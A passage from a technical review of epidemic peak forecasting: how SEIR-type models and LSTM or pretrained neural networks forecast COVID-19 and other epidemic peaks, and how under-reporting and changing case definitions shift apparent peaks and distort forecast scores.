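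From the early part of the curve, it is very hard to tell which of these will happen. Take the typical values that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain, with β at 0.425 per day, q at 0.062 and r + μ at 0.021, and vary only p:

| Share of confined people who leave each day | Peak after confinement begins |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 days |
| 0.2% | 62 days |
| 0.3% | 87 days |
| 0.4% | None until immunity builds up |

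After 18 days of confinement, the first and last of these epidemics differ by less than 5% in active cases. No country's case counts were that accurate in March 2020, so both curves would fit the data about equally well.

Castro and colleagues used a Bayesian method to fit their model to Spanish data up to 29 March, 18 days after schools and universities closed. The method produces many sets of parameter values, weighted by how well they fit. The curve was already bending, but only 26% of the fitted epidemics peaked because of confinement. In the other 74%, infections slowed and then continued to grow.

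Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April, but the 26% estimate applied to the measures in place before 30 March, when the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The peak therefore does not show that the estimate was too low.

The uncertainty remained after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October. Other modellers gave firmer end dates. *Predicting COVID-19 cases using bidirectional LSTM on multivariate time series* (Ben Said, Erradi and colleagues, 2021) mentions a single-peak SIR model that predicted the epidemic in Iran would end in June 2020, but it was still going on in February 2021.

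Castro and colleagues argue that better data would not solve the problem. They generated noise-free case counts from their own model, using parameter values for which confinement fails, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The fit still gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. This test is less convincing than the Spanish one, because their method allows for noise even where there is none, and exact data from a known model should in principle identify its parameters. But real data are never exact and no model matches the real process, so their conclusion still holds in practice, and forecasters can give only probabilities, not a date, when an epidemic is near the threshold between being slowed and being stopped.

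### Forecasts for Japan, Italy and India

*Prediction of the Epidemic Peak of Coronavirus Disease in Japan, 2020* (Kuniya, 2020), published on 13 March 2020, gave one of the first peak forecasts. It used cases reported up to 29 February, when Japan had fewer than 250. In its SEIR model, people spent an average of five days in the exposed stage and ten in the infectious stage, and the fit gave an R0 of 2.6. The forecast peak was 10 August if officials identified 10% of infectious people, and 12 July if they identified only 1%.

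The two dates differ because the simulated outbreaks start at different sizes. Kuniya assumed one identified case on 15 January, which means 10 infectious people if officials find 10% of them and 100 if they find 1%. With these parameters infections grow by about 8% a day, so the smaller outbreak takes four weeks to reach 100 infectious people.

At the peak of this forecast, about 20 million people in Japan would have been infectious at once. The government declared a state of emergency on 7 April, new cases then fell, and the emergency ended on 25 May. Another wave peaked in early August, close to one of Kuniya's dates, but with fewer than 2,000 reported cases a day, it was far smaller than the forecast peak.

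Kuniya's 95% interval for the later date ran from 24 July to 31 August, but it covered only the uncertainty in β, not possible changes in people's behaviour. Kuniya also simulated interventions that reduced transmission by 25% from 1 March. A one-month reduction moved the peak from 12 July to 23 July, and a six-month reduction moved it to 14 September. Neither result was close to what happened, because a 25% reduction still leaves each case infecting almost two people.

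The Italian forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Fanelli and Piazza fitted an SIR model with a separate group for deaths to data up to 15 March 2020. The model forecast a peak of 26,000 infected people around 21 March and a final death toll of about 18,000. The news site The Local reported the first fall in active infections on 20 April, from 108,257 the day before. The peak was four weeks later than forecast and four times as high, and 24,114 people had died by then. An earlier version of their article, submitted on 12 March, had forecast only 15,000 infected at the peak. A few more days of data raised that number by almost three quarters but did not change the forecast date.

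A model with constant transmission can give a peak that is too low if its pool of susceptible people is too small, because the pool runs out quickly and the curve turns down early. Even if official counts included only one infection in ten, a peak of 26,000 recorded infections among 60 million susceptible people would need an R0 of about 1.1, far too low for the growth Italy was seeing. The fitted model must therefore have had a much smaller pool. When a modeller estimates the size of the pool from the data, any early slowdown in reported cases can look like the epidemic running out of people to infect.

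Fanelli and Piazza were forecasting the number of people currently infected in Italy, which peaked a month after daily new cases did. Their date is closer to the peak in daily new cases, which came 29 days after the first case, around 20 March, according to *On the use of growth models to understand epidemic outbreaks*.

*Extended SIR Prediction of the Epidemics Trend of COVID-19 in Italy* included the lockdown in its forecast of 182,051 total cases (95% interval 116,114 to 274,378), with turning points on 23 March and 1 April. The Italian Ministry of Health had already counted 183,957 cases by 21 April, with thousands more still to come. The wide interval was the useful part of the forecast, because the curve that *On the use of growth models to understand epidemic outbreaks* fits to cases up to July levels off within it, at about 253,000.

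The strongest evidence for an SEIR-type model comes from India. Kishore, Sahoo and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of COVID19 Outbreak in India using SEIR model*, fitted a generalized version to data from 15 April to 9 June 2020. The model predicted three months ahead that active cases would peak on 10 September, and the actual peak came on 17 September. It predicted too few cases, which the researchers attribute to the government relaxing restrictions after 31 May.

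Kishore and colleagues had data up to 18 October when they wrote the article, so they tested the model on held-back data rather than forecasting in real time. The way the model produces its peak also calls for caution. It adds a protected group to the usual ones, for people who isolate or take enough precautions to avoid infection. Susceptible people move into this group at a constant rate of 0.97% a day and never leave it. Infectious people go into quarantine at 0.0431 per day and transmit at 0.1423 per day, so infections start to fall when the susceptible share drops below 0.0431/0.1423, or 30%. At 0.97% a day, the share reaches that level 123 days after 15 April, on 16 August. The number of people in quarantine, which the model treats as active cases, peaks a few weeks later.

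These three rates therefore set the peak date almost entirely, and the number of infections has very little influence on it, so the date could be nearly right even though the case numbers were wrong. It also means the model has to peak. Kishore and colleagues took their model from an earlier one of this type, which Castro and colleagues criticize for ignoring people who do not stay confined. The assumption that people stay confined was a poor fit for India, where people were leaving lockdown from June while the model kept moving them into protection. If the daily rate had been a tenth lower, the peak would have come about two weeks later. One nearly correct date, produced under a false assumption, is weak evidence that the model could predict the peak date elsewhere.

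| | Data up to | Made before the peak? | Assumption about contact | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Kuniya) | 29 February 2020 | Yes | Constant, with separate runs at 25% less transmission | Peak on 12 July or 10 August | Cases fell during the April emergency |
| Italy (Fanelli and Piazza) | 15 March 2020 | Yes | Constant, with separate runs for containment | 26,000 infected on 21 March | 108,257 active infections on 19 April |
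| Spain (Castro and colleagues) | 29 March 2020 | Used only data from before the peak | March measures continue | 26% chance that confinement produces a peak | Peak around 18 April, after tighter measures |
| India (Kishore and colleagues) | 9 June 2020 | No, tested on held-back data | People steadily move into protection | Peak on 10 September | Peak on 17 September, with more cases than forecast |

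### The Austin forecasts

Each of these studies made forecasts from only one or two starting dates, so luck plays a large part in how accurate they look. *The Disutility of SEIR Model Forecasts During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts from 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium had published them for the Austin area, where they influenced the city's staged restrictions. Some of the researchers work at the same university. For each of the 20 days after each date, they subtracted the actual numbers of hospital patients, intensive care patients and deaths from the forecast numbers.

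The forecasts were too high on the whole, and the overestimate was larger for dates further ahead. The median error was above zero, so a few extreme forecasts cannot explain the bias. Sudhakar and colleagues compared periods when the 14-day average was rising with periods when it was falling. For hospital and intensive care patients, the errors were larger, more variable and more strongly upward during rises. Forecasts of deaths were less biased, and their errors were similar in both periods.

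One would expect this pattern if the model projected recent transmission forward while people in Austin were becoming more cautious. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest several other causes, such as unsuitable mobility data, the wrong latent period, or the assumption that people within a group mix at random, but they did not test any of them.

It is also not entirely clear which model Sudhakar and colleagues evaluated. They first describe the University of Texas model as a statistical one that fits a curve to daily deaths using mobile-phone data, with no susceptible, exposed or infectious compartments. Later they describe an SEIR model in which phone data affect the transmission rate, and they blame the errors on its structure. The forecasts of hospital and intensive care patients in Austin most likely came from the SEIR model, but the paper does not separate its results by model or version.

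If so, transmission in the Austin model was not constant, which weakens some of their arguments. They cite Wuhan, for example, where less than 0.5% of people had caught the virus by the time new infections almost stopped, while SIR models generally gave 25% to 70%. This is a good objection to models that ignore changes in contact, but the Austin model included them. Its forecasts still depended on assumptions about what people would do next.

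Sudhakar and colleagues also repeat a survey's claim that SIR models underestimate peaks and overestimate how long epidemics last. Grant had concluded the same from simulations of stage durations. But a tendency to underestimate peaks cannot explain forecasts that were too high during surges.

The study's claim that its findings apply to all models based on differential equations goes well beyond its evidence, which comes from one city and one modelling group. The study did not compare the forecasts with a no-change baseline or another type of model, and did not score the date or height of any peak. It also measured errors in numbers of patients rather than percentages, so the same relative error counts for more when hospitals are full. The study is good evidence that the Austin forecasts tended to be too high, especially for hospitals during surges, but it cannot show whether another method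 would have done better.

### When is a curve a forecast?

Kuniya returned to the Japanese forecast in August 2020, in *Evaluation of the effect of the state of emergency*. Reported cases had followed the predicted curve until about two weeks into the emergency, then fell below it. Kuniya estimated that contact had fallen by 86% during the emergency, and suggested that without it, cases might have continued along the curve. On this view, the forecast assumed that people would keep meeting as before, so the lower case numbers after they cut contact cannot refute it. Castro and colleagues similarly argue that SIR-type models can at most estimate how likely different epidemic courses are under specific measures.

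If the condition behind a scenario never came true, the outcome does not count against the scenario, but it does not count in its favour either, and a hospital still does not know how many beds it will need. Kuniya also presented the work as a prediction, both in the title and in the stated aim of helping people act before the summer, when Tokyo was due to host the Olympics. He did warn that large social changes could alter the result.

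The condition can also be implausible. With 20 million people infectious at once, many people would have stayed at home whatever the government did. Japan's emergency relied on requests rather than compulsion, so much of the 86% must have been voluntary, and some of it might have happened without a declaration.

One can test a scenario by rerunning the model with the changes in contact that actually took place. Kuniya's second article does this only partly, because its figure of 86% came from fitting the model to the case counts. A stronger test would take the fall in contact from separate data, such as phone records, and check whether the model gives the right number of cases. Even this would be imperfect, since people can make each contact safer without moving around less.

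Changes in behaviour after a forecast was made could explain a good part of the error in the Austin forecasts at twenty days, but less of it at five. If people in Austin reached hospital nearly two weeks after infection, as they did in France, a new restriction would have had little effect on the number of hospital patients five days later, so errors at that range must have come from the model or its data. The city used the forecasts to decide on restrictions, so some that turned out too high may have helped prevent the surges they predicted.

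## How neural networks forecast a turning point

SEIR forecasts often failed because modellers had to assume how much contact people would have. A neural network needs no such assumption, but it can learn to forecast a peak only if its training data contain peaks. Many neural forecasts of COVID-19 used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series one day at a time and retains information from earlier days.

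### Inside an LSTM

Developers first choose how many past days of data the network will use. In *Evaluation of models for multi-step forecasting of hand, foot and mouth disease*, Geng, Ma and colleagues (2023) used the previous 14 days of cases, weather and air pollution. Ben Said and colleagues used six days of COVID-19 cases and lockdown levels. Developers usually rescale the inputs, for example to a range of 0 to 1, so that quantities with large values do not dominate.

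The network works through the window from the oldest day to the latest. For each day t, it combines that day's data xₜ with its own output hₜ₋₁ and memory Cₜ₋₁ from the day before:

- Forget gate: f = σ(W₁·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b₁)
- Input gate: i = σ(W₂·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b₂)
- Candidate memory: c = tanh(W₃·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b₃)
- Output gate: o = σ(W₄·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b₄)
- New memory: Cₜ = f·Cₜ₋₁ + i·c
- New output: hₜ = o·tanh(Cₜ)

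The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. The gates use σ, so each is a fraction. The forget gate f is the share of the old memory to keep, the input gate i is the share of the candidate to add, and the output gate o is the share of the result to pass on. Suppose a memory cell holds 0.6, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.4. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74. With an output gate of 0.8, the cell's output is 0.8 × tanh(0.74), or about 0.5. A small forecasting network has a few dozen of these cells.

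After the last day of the window, a final layer turns the cells' outputs into a forecast, usually as a weighted sum. Since no output can go above 1 or below −1, this sum has an upper limit. If cases rise far above anything in the training data, the forecast tends to flatten out too low. In *Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era*, for example, an LSTM and two other networks got the timing of the influenza season about right but underestimated the peaks after the pandemic, which were higher than the earlier ones. A baseline that assumed no change scored best.

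Training adjusts the weights W and b to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Geng and colleagues, Ben Said and colleagues, and many others use the mean squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)².

### Forecasting several days ahead

To feed a network's predictions back in, the program adds the forecast for the next day to the input window, drops the oldest day and runs the network again. With a 14-day window, the input for the fifteenth forecast day consists entirely of earlier forecasts.

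Small errors build up quickly this way. Suppose a city has a steady 1,000 cases a day and the network overestimates growth by 2% at each step. It forecasts 1,020 cases for tomorrow, 1,149 after a week, 1,319 after two weeks and 1,741 after four. The network can't correct the error because it uses its own rising forecasts as input, as if they were observed cases.

Developers can train one network to forecast all the days at once, or a separate network for each number of days ahead. Ayoobi, Sharifrazi and colleagues (2021) used separate networks in *Time Series Forecasting of New Cases and New Deaths Rate for COVID-19* to forecast one, three and seven days ahead in Australia and Iran.

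*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on held-out data for influenza-like illness in ten US regions. One week ahead, the LSTM that fed its predictions back in had a mean squared error of 0.121, against 0.145 for the LSTM that forecast all the weeks at once. Four weeks ahead, the second LSTM's error was 11% lower, at 0.735 against 0.829. But this was still about five times its one-week error, so most of the growth in error came from the difficulty of forecasting further ahead.

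In *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Du, Dong and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to make forecasts for all 50 US states one week at a time, feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. A second network forecast the other inputs, such as people's movements, which could introduce further errors. The researchers made the forecasts retrospectively, using data that would have been available at the time. Over 52 weeks from August 2020, the average error in weekly cases was 22% one week ahead, 32% two weeks ahead, 44% three weeks ahead and 57% four weeks ahead. The forecasts were less accurate around turning points, especially when falling cases levelled off.

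### Why the forecast peak comes late

Early in an outbreak, the training data may contain only rising case counts. If cases have grown by 10% a day throughout, every training example pairs a run of rising counts with still higher ones. A network that multiplies the latest count by 1.1 fits these examples perfectly, and nothing in the data shows when growth will stop. If the network's forecast does flatten, that may only be because its outputs have reached their limit.

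More days of data help less when they all come from a single wave. A developer can make 180 examples from 200 days of counts, each with a 14-day input and a 7-day output, but if those days cover only one wave, every example comes from the same rise, peak and fall.

Even when a neural network has several waves to learn from, training it to minimise squared error favours cautious forecasts. If the latest count is 1,000, and after similar windows in the past cases rose to 1,300 half the time and fell to 700 the other half, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 1,000, which means predicting no change.

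A simple formula shows what this does to a peak. If a forecast depends only on the latest count and is a straight-line function of it, the version with the lowest squared error is

forecast = average + r·(latest count − average),

where r is the correlation between counts that many days apart. This assumes that the average and the spread of the counts stay the same over time. The forecast is highest when the latest count is highest, so a forecast for 15 days ahead peaks 15 days late. Since r is below 1, the forecast peak is also too low.

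An LSTM takes a window of recent counts as input, so it can detect that growth is slowing. Its forecast then depends on how far it extrapolates the latest trend. In the table below, cases number 36, 64 and 84 on the first three days and peak at 100 on day 5. Each forecast was made two days ahead, either by repeating the latest count or by adding to it some or all of the latest daily change for each of the two days.

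| Day | Actual cases | Repeat the latest count | Add half the trend | Add the full trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 92 | 120 |
| 5 | **100** | 84 | 104 | **124** |
| 6 | 96 | 96 | **108** | 120 |
| 7 | 84 | **100** | 104 | 108 |
| 8 | 64 | 96 | 92 | 88 |
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 72 | 60 |
| Root mean squared error | | 28.5 | 21.0 | 24.0 |

Repeating the latest count gives a peak of the right height two days late. Adding the full trend gets the date right but makes the peak 24% too high. Adding half the trend gives the lowest error of the three, but the peak is a day late. The share of the trend that minimizes squared error over these six days is about 62%, which still puts the peak on day 6. Training on squared error can therefore produce a late peak even when a forecast with the right date is available.

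### Measured lags in Chengdu

Geng and colleagues measured this lag in hand, foot and mouth disease, which mostly affects young children, using daily cases in the Chinese city of Chengdu from 2011 to 2017. They trained their networks on the first 80% of the days, used the next 10% to choose settings and tested on the last 10%, which contained two peaks. The disease usually peaks twice a year there, so the training data contained about eleven peaks.

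| Days ahead | LSTM: days late | Best network: days late | No-change baseline: days late (calculated) | LSTM: error in peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 11.4% |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 23.8% |
| 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 24.6% |
| 12 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 25.8% |
| 15 | 17 | 16.5 | 15 | 25.2% |

The LSTM's lag always equals the forecast distance plus two days, which means it issued its highest forecast two days after cases peaked. A no-change baseline, which Geng and colleagues did not report, would have issued its highest forecast on the day of the peak. The extra two days may come from smoothing noisy daily counts, since an average of the last five days peaks about two days after a smooth wave does.

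The best network used one LSTM to process the input window and another to generate the forecast, with a mechanism that gave more weight to the most relevant inputs. It had the lowest average error at every forecast distance but never beat the no-change baseline on timing. Geng and colleagues say in their discussion that it can detect a peak 17 days in advance, but their results show a delay of 16.5 days.

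These figures come from two peaks of a seasonal disease in one city, so they cannot establish the usual lag for COVID-19. They do show that training on many earlier peaks may not remove the lag. Adding transmission equations to the network may not remove it either. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) found that a network containing SIR equations predicted an influenza peak up to four weeks later than it occurred.

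### COVID-19 forecasts for Canada and India

In *Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks*, Chimmula and Zhang (2020) trained an LSTM on data up to 31 March 2020, when cases in Canada were still rising. They forecast a peak within two weeks and a possible end to the outbreak around June, but they do not explain how a network trained on a rising series produced either date. The model's reported accuracy of about 93% was measured on the last fifth of the same data, so it reflects how well the network followed the rise.

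*Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (Chandra, Jain and Chauhan, 2022) dates the peak in Canada's daily cases to 2 May and calls Chimmula and Zhang's forecast "somewhat close". If the two weeks in that forecast ran from the end of the data, the predicted peak was about two and a half weeks too early. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread* describes the forecast's June end date as accurate for the first wave. But Chimmula and Zhang expected the pandemic itself to end within three months, with perhaps a few small clusters until December. *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data* notes that Canada had recorded 122,392 cases by 17 August, with no end in sight. A larger second wave followed in the autumn.

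Another LSTM forecast, described in *The role of the mass vaccination programme in combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, was much further off. It predicted fewer than 1,000 cases a day in Iran by mid-November 2020, when the country was reporting more than 10,000.

In autumn 2021, after two large waves in India, Chandra and colleagues forecast the country's cases 60 days ahead by feeding an LSTM's predictions back into it. The model predicted a steady decline through October and November, so they concluded that another wave in those months was unlikely. Cases did keep falling, and the next wave, caused by the Omicron variant, came in January 2022. The forecast was correct, but cases were already falling, so extending the trend would have given the same answer, and the 60 days contained no turning point.

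The testing of the model behind the outlook was also flawed, because Chandra and colleagues chose a version trained on randomly shuffled days, so its training data included days later than some of those it was tested on. For India as a whole, one type of LSTM had a typical error of about 10,700 cases a day on shuffled data, but about 62,600 when it was trained on data up to mid-May 2021 and used to forecast the following months.

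### What extra inputs add

Case counts alone may show a turning point only after it has happened, but other data can change earlier. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases a week. An old variant causes 900 of them and is falling by 30% a week, while a new one causes 100 and is doubling every week. Total cases will be 830 next week, 841 the week after and 1,109 the week after that. A network that has only the totals will probably forecast a further fall. Separate counts for each variant would give it evidence from the start that cases will rise.

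Du and colleagues tested whether variant data improved a neural network's forecasts in 39 US states that had sequenced the virus from at least 5% of cases in summer 2021. They multiplied each variant's share by total cases and gave the network the resulting series. For forecasts made between 20 June and 25 July, the network with variant data was more accurate than the same network without it, especially three and four weeks ahead. In most of these states, the benefit appeared within two weeks of the Delta variant passing an average share of 15%. Once Delta had replaced the other variants, the extra data made the forecasts worse for a while.

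Their test assumed that variant data arrive after seven days, but the average delay was 26 days. Delta took about two months to take over and Omicron about one, so with the real delay, the data on Omicron would have arrived when its takeover was almost complete.

Du and colleagues also compared networks with different sets of inputs. The network using only health data, such as cases and hospitalizations, did worst. Adding mobility data and symptom surveys improved the forecasts, particularly those further into the future. Weather data did not help between August 2020 and February 2021 but did in the following six months.

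Data from other regions can include peaks that a region has not yet had. Chandra and colleagues found that such data can help or hurt. For the months after mid-May 2021, giving an LSTM the counts from individual states cut its typical error for India as a whole from 35,540 to 13,325 cases a day. Adding neighbouring states made almost no difference for Maharashtra (1,925 against 1,983) but raised the error for Delhi from 266 to 1,693. With only two national waves to learn from, a network with more inputs can easily pick up relationships that do not last.

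Pooling also works badly when regions are at different stages. Du and colleagues trained one network on all the states together. In late 2020, cases in the Midwest began to fall while they were still rising elsewhere, and the researchers suggest that the national pattern made the Midwestern forecasts less accurate. Ben Said and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of problem by grouping countries with similar populations, incomes and health systems. But they forecast Qatar's cumulative cases, which cannot fall, and only one day ahead, so their good results are weak evidence that the method can forecast peaks.

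### Networks trained on many series

Neural models still have advantages over SEIR models. Developers do not have to specify how people will respond to a lockdown or how many remain susceptible, and they can add almost any data that might provide an early signal. Retraining is also simple. When Jafari and colleagues retrained a network every 10 weeks instead of every 200, its average squared error fell by about 4%. A single network can learn from many places and diseases, which helps most at the start of an outbreak, when local data are scarce.

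Pretrained forecasters take this pooling furthest. Developers train a large network on many time series from different fields, and users can apply it to a new series with little or no further training. The training data can include thousands of peaks, some of them artificial. Mantis, for example, was trained entirely on simulated outbreaks. *Reservoir* (2026) reports that public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (Liu, Ni and Wang, 2025) reports that a model trained on past epidemics beat strong alternatives across 17 diseases without further training.

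Jafari and colleagues measured how much pretraining reduces forecast error. A network trained only on influenza-like illness had an average squared error of 0.439 over four weeks. Training it first on influenza hospitalizations reduced this to 0.412, and training it first on road traffic data reduced it to 0.422. Pretraining on traffic data, which contain no information about disease, therefore gave more than half the improvement that pretraining on hospitalizations did. Most of the improvement was in the third and fourth weeks.

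Pretrained models without further training did much worse in the same study. The best of several versions of Chronos, a pretrained forecaster from Amazon, had an error of 0.683, compared with 0.449 for an LSTM that forecast all four weeks at once. Newer pretrained models look better. *EpiCastBench* (2026) found that Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM had the lowest typical errors across many epidemic datasets, though their errors grew the further ahead they forecast. No single model is best everywhere. In *EpiGuard* (2026), one pretrained model did best on Chinese disease data and another on US data.

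The strongest result so far comes from Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*. They tested the model on respiratory infections and influenza-like illness in 31 European countries, using 67 forecast dates between October 2024 and January 2026. They compared its forecasts with the combined forecast of RespiCast, a European forecast hub whose contributors include SEIR-type models. Chronos-2 was about as good one week ahead and had a better weighted interval score at longer horizons. It did better still when it forecast all the countries together. The test period covers one full winter and part of another, so it includes real peaks.

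But Ansari and colleagues did not score the date or height of those peaks, and a model can have a good average score and still miss a peak. In *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, an LSTM trained only on the previous season had the best score of any individual model in the 2023–24 US flu season but failed to predict the peak in late December. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) found the same problem in simulated epidemics, where several models with competitive average errors got the peak wrong. They predicted it too early when they overestimated growth and too late when they damped growth too much.

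More training data cannot help a model predict a change if nothing in the recent data points to it. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tested an SEIR model, a statistical model and a combination of the two just before a sharp rise in transmission, and none of them predicted it. A pretrained network would have the same limit if a government closed schools the day after the forecast.

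## How under-reporting moves the peak and distorts the scoring

The neural networks described so far learned mostly from official counts, and modellers fitted many SEIR-type models to the same data. Official case counts leave out infected people who never take a test, and they include the others only after a delay. If health authorities report a share ρ of infections, each one d days after it happened, then

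reported cases on day t = ρ × new infections on day t − d.

The delay differs from person to person, so each day's count includes infections from many earlier days. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) write the count as a weighted sum of the infections on those days. The varying delays make the reported wave slightly lower and broader than the wave of infections.

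### When the reporting rate is constant

If the fraction of infections reported, ρ, and the reporting delay, d, stay constant, reported cases peak d days after infections do, at ρ times the height. They also grow at the same percentage rate, as *Challenges in control of COVID-19* points out, because multiplying every count by the same number does not change percentage growth. A neural network that forecasts reported cases from past reported cases therefore does not need an estimate of ρ.

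An SEIR model needs the reporting rate, ρ, to forecast the height of the reported peak. Suppose a city of a million people has an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 and reports 20% of infections. Reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, so a modeller can estimate R0 correctly and expect 23% of the city, or 233,000 people, to be exposed or infectious at the peak. Only 47,000 of them will appear in the official figures. A modeller who assumes that every infection is reported will forecast a reported peak of 233,000, which is too high by a factor of 1/ρ, or five.

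The forecast peak will also be too late. The model starts with a fifth of the real number of infections, so it has to grow fivefold to reach the point where the real epidemic already is. At a growth rate r, this takes

ln(1/ρ)/r days.

With a growth rate r of 0.1 per day, the delay is ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 days. Kuniya's two forecast peaks for Japan were 29 days apart for the same reason.

These errors apply to waves that end through immunity. If a wave ends because people cut their contacts, as most waves did in spring 2020, the date of its peak depends on when they do so, and a constant ρ hardly matters. A modeller can also estimate the number of susceptible people as part of the fit. In the example above, the best fit would be a pool of about 200,000, the city's population times ρ, and the forecast of reported cases would then be right. But the size of the pool is hard to estimate from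 counts before the peak.

A forecast for Brazil shows how hard it is to tell these errors apart. Afonso, Azevedo and da Silva (2020), in *Epidemic Analysis of COVID-19 in Brazil by a Generalized SEIR Model*, treated laboratory-confirmed cases as the whole infectious group, though they acknowledge that since mid-March the health ministry had recommended testing only serious cases wherever the virus was spreading in the community. An ordinary SEIR model gave numbers that were too high. Under-reporting could explain this, but so could the model's omission of falling contact. They preferred a version in which people steadily move into a protected group, as in the Indian model of Kishore and colleagues. This version fitted the data up to 21 May 2020 well and put the peak in July, at 982,000 current infections. The good fit does not show whether the protected group represents people's caution or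 makes up for missing cases.

### When the reporting rate changes

During the first waves, most countries were rapidly expanding testing, which affects ρ, the share of infections that are reported. The daily growth rate of reported cases is the growth rate of infections plus the growth rate of ρ. If more testing raises ρ by 3% a day, reported cases peak only when infections are already falling by 3% a day. Reported cases peak too early if ρ is falling by 3% a day, because infections are still growing by 3% a day at that point.

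The gap between the true and reported peaks is longer when the wave is flatter. For a bell-shaped wave with a standard deviation of w days, the gap in days is w² times the daily growth rate of the reporting rate ρ. If ρ grows by 3% a day, the gap is about six days when w is 14 and twelve days when w is 20. On a long plateau, reported cases can keep rising as long as testing expands.

A changing ρ also affects forecasts made before the peak, because modellers estimate R0 from the growth rate of reported cases. Suppose people spend an average of three days exposed and four days infectious, and infections grow at 0.10 per day. R0 is then 1.8, and 12% of the population is exposed or infectious at the peak. If ρ grows at 0.03 per day, reported cases grow at 0.13 per day, so the estimated R0 is 2.1 and the forecast peak is 17%.

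Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, studied this bias in a simulated SEIR epidemic among a million people. When a constant 10% of cases were reported, after an average delay of 6.6 days, they estimated R0 correctly. Their estimate was too high when the reported fraction ρ rose steadily and too low when ρ fell steadily. A sudden change in who could get a test temporarily distorted the estimate of the current reproduction number by up to a factor of two.

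They suggest watching the share of tests that come back positive, since a change in it may mean that ρ is changing. But the share also falls when laboratories test more uninfected people, which does not bias the estimates. A change in the delay distorts the estimates but is harder to spot, because it leaves the share of positive tests roughly the same.

### Apparent peaks in Italy and Germany

Carletti, Fanelli and Piazza (2020), in *COVID-19*, tried to measure how far changes in reporting had moved peaks in real data. They used deaths in 16 countries up to 16 May 2020, assuming that errors in death counts stay fairly constant. In their model, a fixed share of currently infected people die each day, so deaths per day peak on the same day as current infections. They estimated current infections from deaths, assuming that 1.2% of infected people die, and compared the estimate with the official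 number of active infections.

Researchers found that Italy's reporting rate rose steeply from the end of March and that the apparent peak came nearly a month after the true one. In Germany, the reporting rate fell, and the apparent peak came while infections were still growing. China's reporting rate was fairly stable, and the apparent and true peaks coincided.

The algebra behind this is sound, but the dates are doubtful. Deaths peak well after infections, so Germany's active infections could have peaked before its deaths did even if its reporting rate had never changed.

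In Italy, reported new cases peaked a month before active infections. If more testing had caused this delay, it should have delayed the peak in new cases too. Part of the delay may come from slow recording of recoveries, which keeps people in the active count after they have recovered. The method of Carletti and colleagues would wrongly count this as a rise in reporting.

Their model fits the death curves closely, but this is also weak support for it, because the fit gives the United States an R0 of 20. They describe this as an effective value that includes the effects of changes in contact, but it shows that fitted values can be far from the biology of the disease.

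Two of the three researchers, Fanelli and Piazza, had earlier forecast a peak of 26,000 for Italy, a quarter of its recorded height. In the later article, all three call that work fundamentally right. Rising reporting could explain part of the gap, but the three researchers' fitted values imply a peak of about 48,000 if reporting had stayed at its early level, still nearly twice the forecast.

### The February 2020 spike in Hubei

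A change in the case definition can create a sudden peak in reported cases. On 12 February 2020, Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan, adopted new criteria that let doctors diagnose pneumonia patients from chest images without a positive laboratory test. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* describes a temporary surge in new cases as a result. According to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*, the province used this definition because it lacked enough laboratory capacity, and only for one week. *The Transmission, Infection Prevention, and Control during the COVID-19 Pandemic in China* attributes the surge in Wuhan mainly to a backlog of patients and to people without typical symptoms, whom the lower diagnostic standard included.

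The epidemic was already shrinking when the spike came. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* covers 29,886 laboratory-confirmed and 21,960 clinically diagnosed cases (42% of the total) in Wuhan up to 24 February. The estimated number of people each case infected fell below 1, the threshold for growth, on 6 February among confirmed cases and on 8 February among clinically diagnosed cases.

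A neural network trained on the daily totals would learn from a jump that had nothing to do with transmission, and fitting an SEIR model by squared error would pull its curve towards the jump. The jump also distorts scores. Suppose a province reports 2,000 cases a day for 29 days and 15,000 on one day because the case definition changed. A forecast of 2,000 every day is right on 29 of the 30 days, but its root mean squared error is about 2,400 cases, more than the province reports on a normal day. Researchers can remove the extra cases or spread them over earlier days, but this choice can change the peak date and the ranking of models, including in the comparisons that use Chinese data.

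### Why case counts do not reveal the reporting rate

Modellers might hope to estimate ρ along with the other parameters. The SIR equations show why this is difficult. Let C be the reported share of the population that is currently infectious, so that C = ρI, and let x stand for βS. Then

- dx/dt = −(β/ρ)·x·C
- dC/dt = (x − γ)·C

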